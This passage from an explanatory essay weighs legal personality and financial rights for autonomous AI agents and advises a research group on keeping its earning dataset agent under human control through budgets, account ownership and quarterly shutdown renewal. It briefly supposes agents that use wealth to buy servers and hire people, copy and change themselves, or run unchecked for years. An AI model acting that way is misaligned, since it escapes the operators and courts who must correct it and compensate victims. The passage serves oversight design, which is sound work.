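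Letting AI agents legally hold money and enforce contracts might make conflict between them and people less likely. An agent with these rights could trade for what it needs instead of having to go through its operator or break rules, and it would have something to lose by causing harm. But the threat of loss works only if losing money matters to the agent's goals and a court can seize the money. Wealth would also help a harmful agent, which could use it to buy more servers and hire people.

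A more modest idea is limited legal personality, which Qu and colleagues compare to the legal status of a company. Someone harmed by an agent could sue it, and a court could fine it or order it to stop. The law could also require it to carry insurance, without giving it anything like human rights. The practical reason is that after an agent has spent years copying and changing itself, its actions may be very hard to trace to a particular developer.

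The main objection is that people would use such agents to escape responsibility. Someone could launch a risky agent, take its profits and leave the victims to sue software that has no money. Qu and colleagues share this worry. They would let courts freeze or seize an agent's money, but the people who enable or profit from the agent would remain liable, especially if they left out required safeguards.

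When nobody knows who launched an agent, there is nobody to hold liable and the agent's own assets may be all that victims can claim, which a supporter of legal personality could cite in its favour. But those assets may not be worth much. If the agent in the Polish experiment had harmed someone, its wallet would have provided at most $22.61 in compensation. Compulsory insurance, or a deposit paid before the agent starts, would protect victims much better than seizing what is left. Both need a person or company to arrange them, which is a good reason to require one for every agent from the beginning.

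A fully independent agent, even a well-intentioned one, has no operator to narrow its access after a mistake, pay for the damage or decide that its work is no longer worth doing. Supporters of full independence would need to show that it brings benefits an agent with an operator can't provide. It is hard to see what those benefits would be for selling data or tidying spreadsheets.

### If the dataset agent starts earning

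The research group can accept the universities' $900 a month without giving up any control. The universities should sign their contracts with the group and pay into the group's bank account, which the agent can't use. The agent's budget stays at $600 until a person changes it, however much the dataset earns. The group keeps the surplus and remains responsible if the data is wrong.

The group should also plan for the possibility that nobody is looking after the agent. An agent without an income eventually stops when someone cancels the payments, but one that earns money can run for years because no one has a reason to check it. The scheduling software could therefore stop the daily run at the end of every quarter unless the data manager renews it. If the data manager and the deputy both left, the agent would stop within three months.

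The data manager should keep a list of the companies the agent depends on, with account numbers, emergency contacts and proof that the group owns the accounts. In the next drill, the deputy can leave the universities' payments running and check that the test agent stops anyway.
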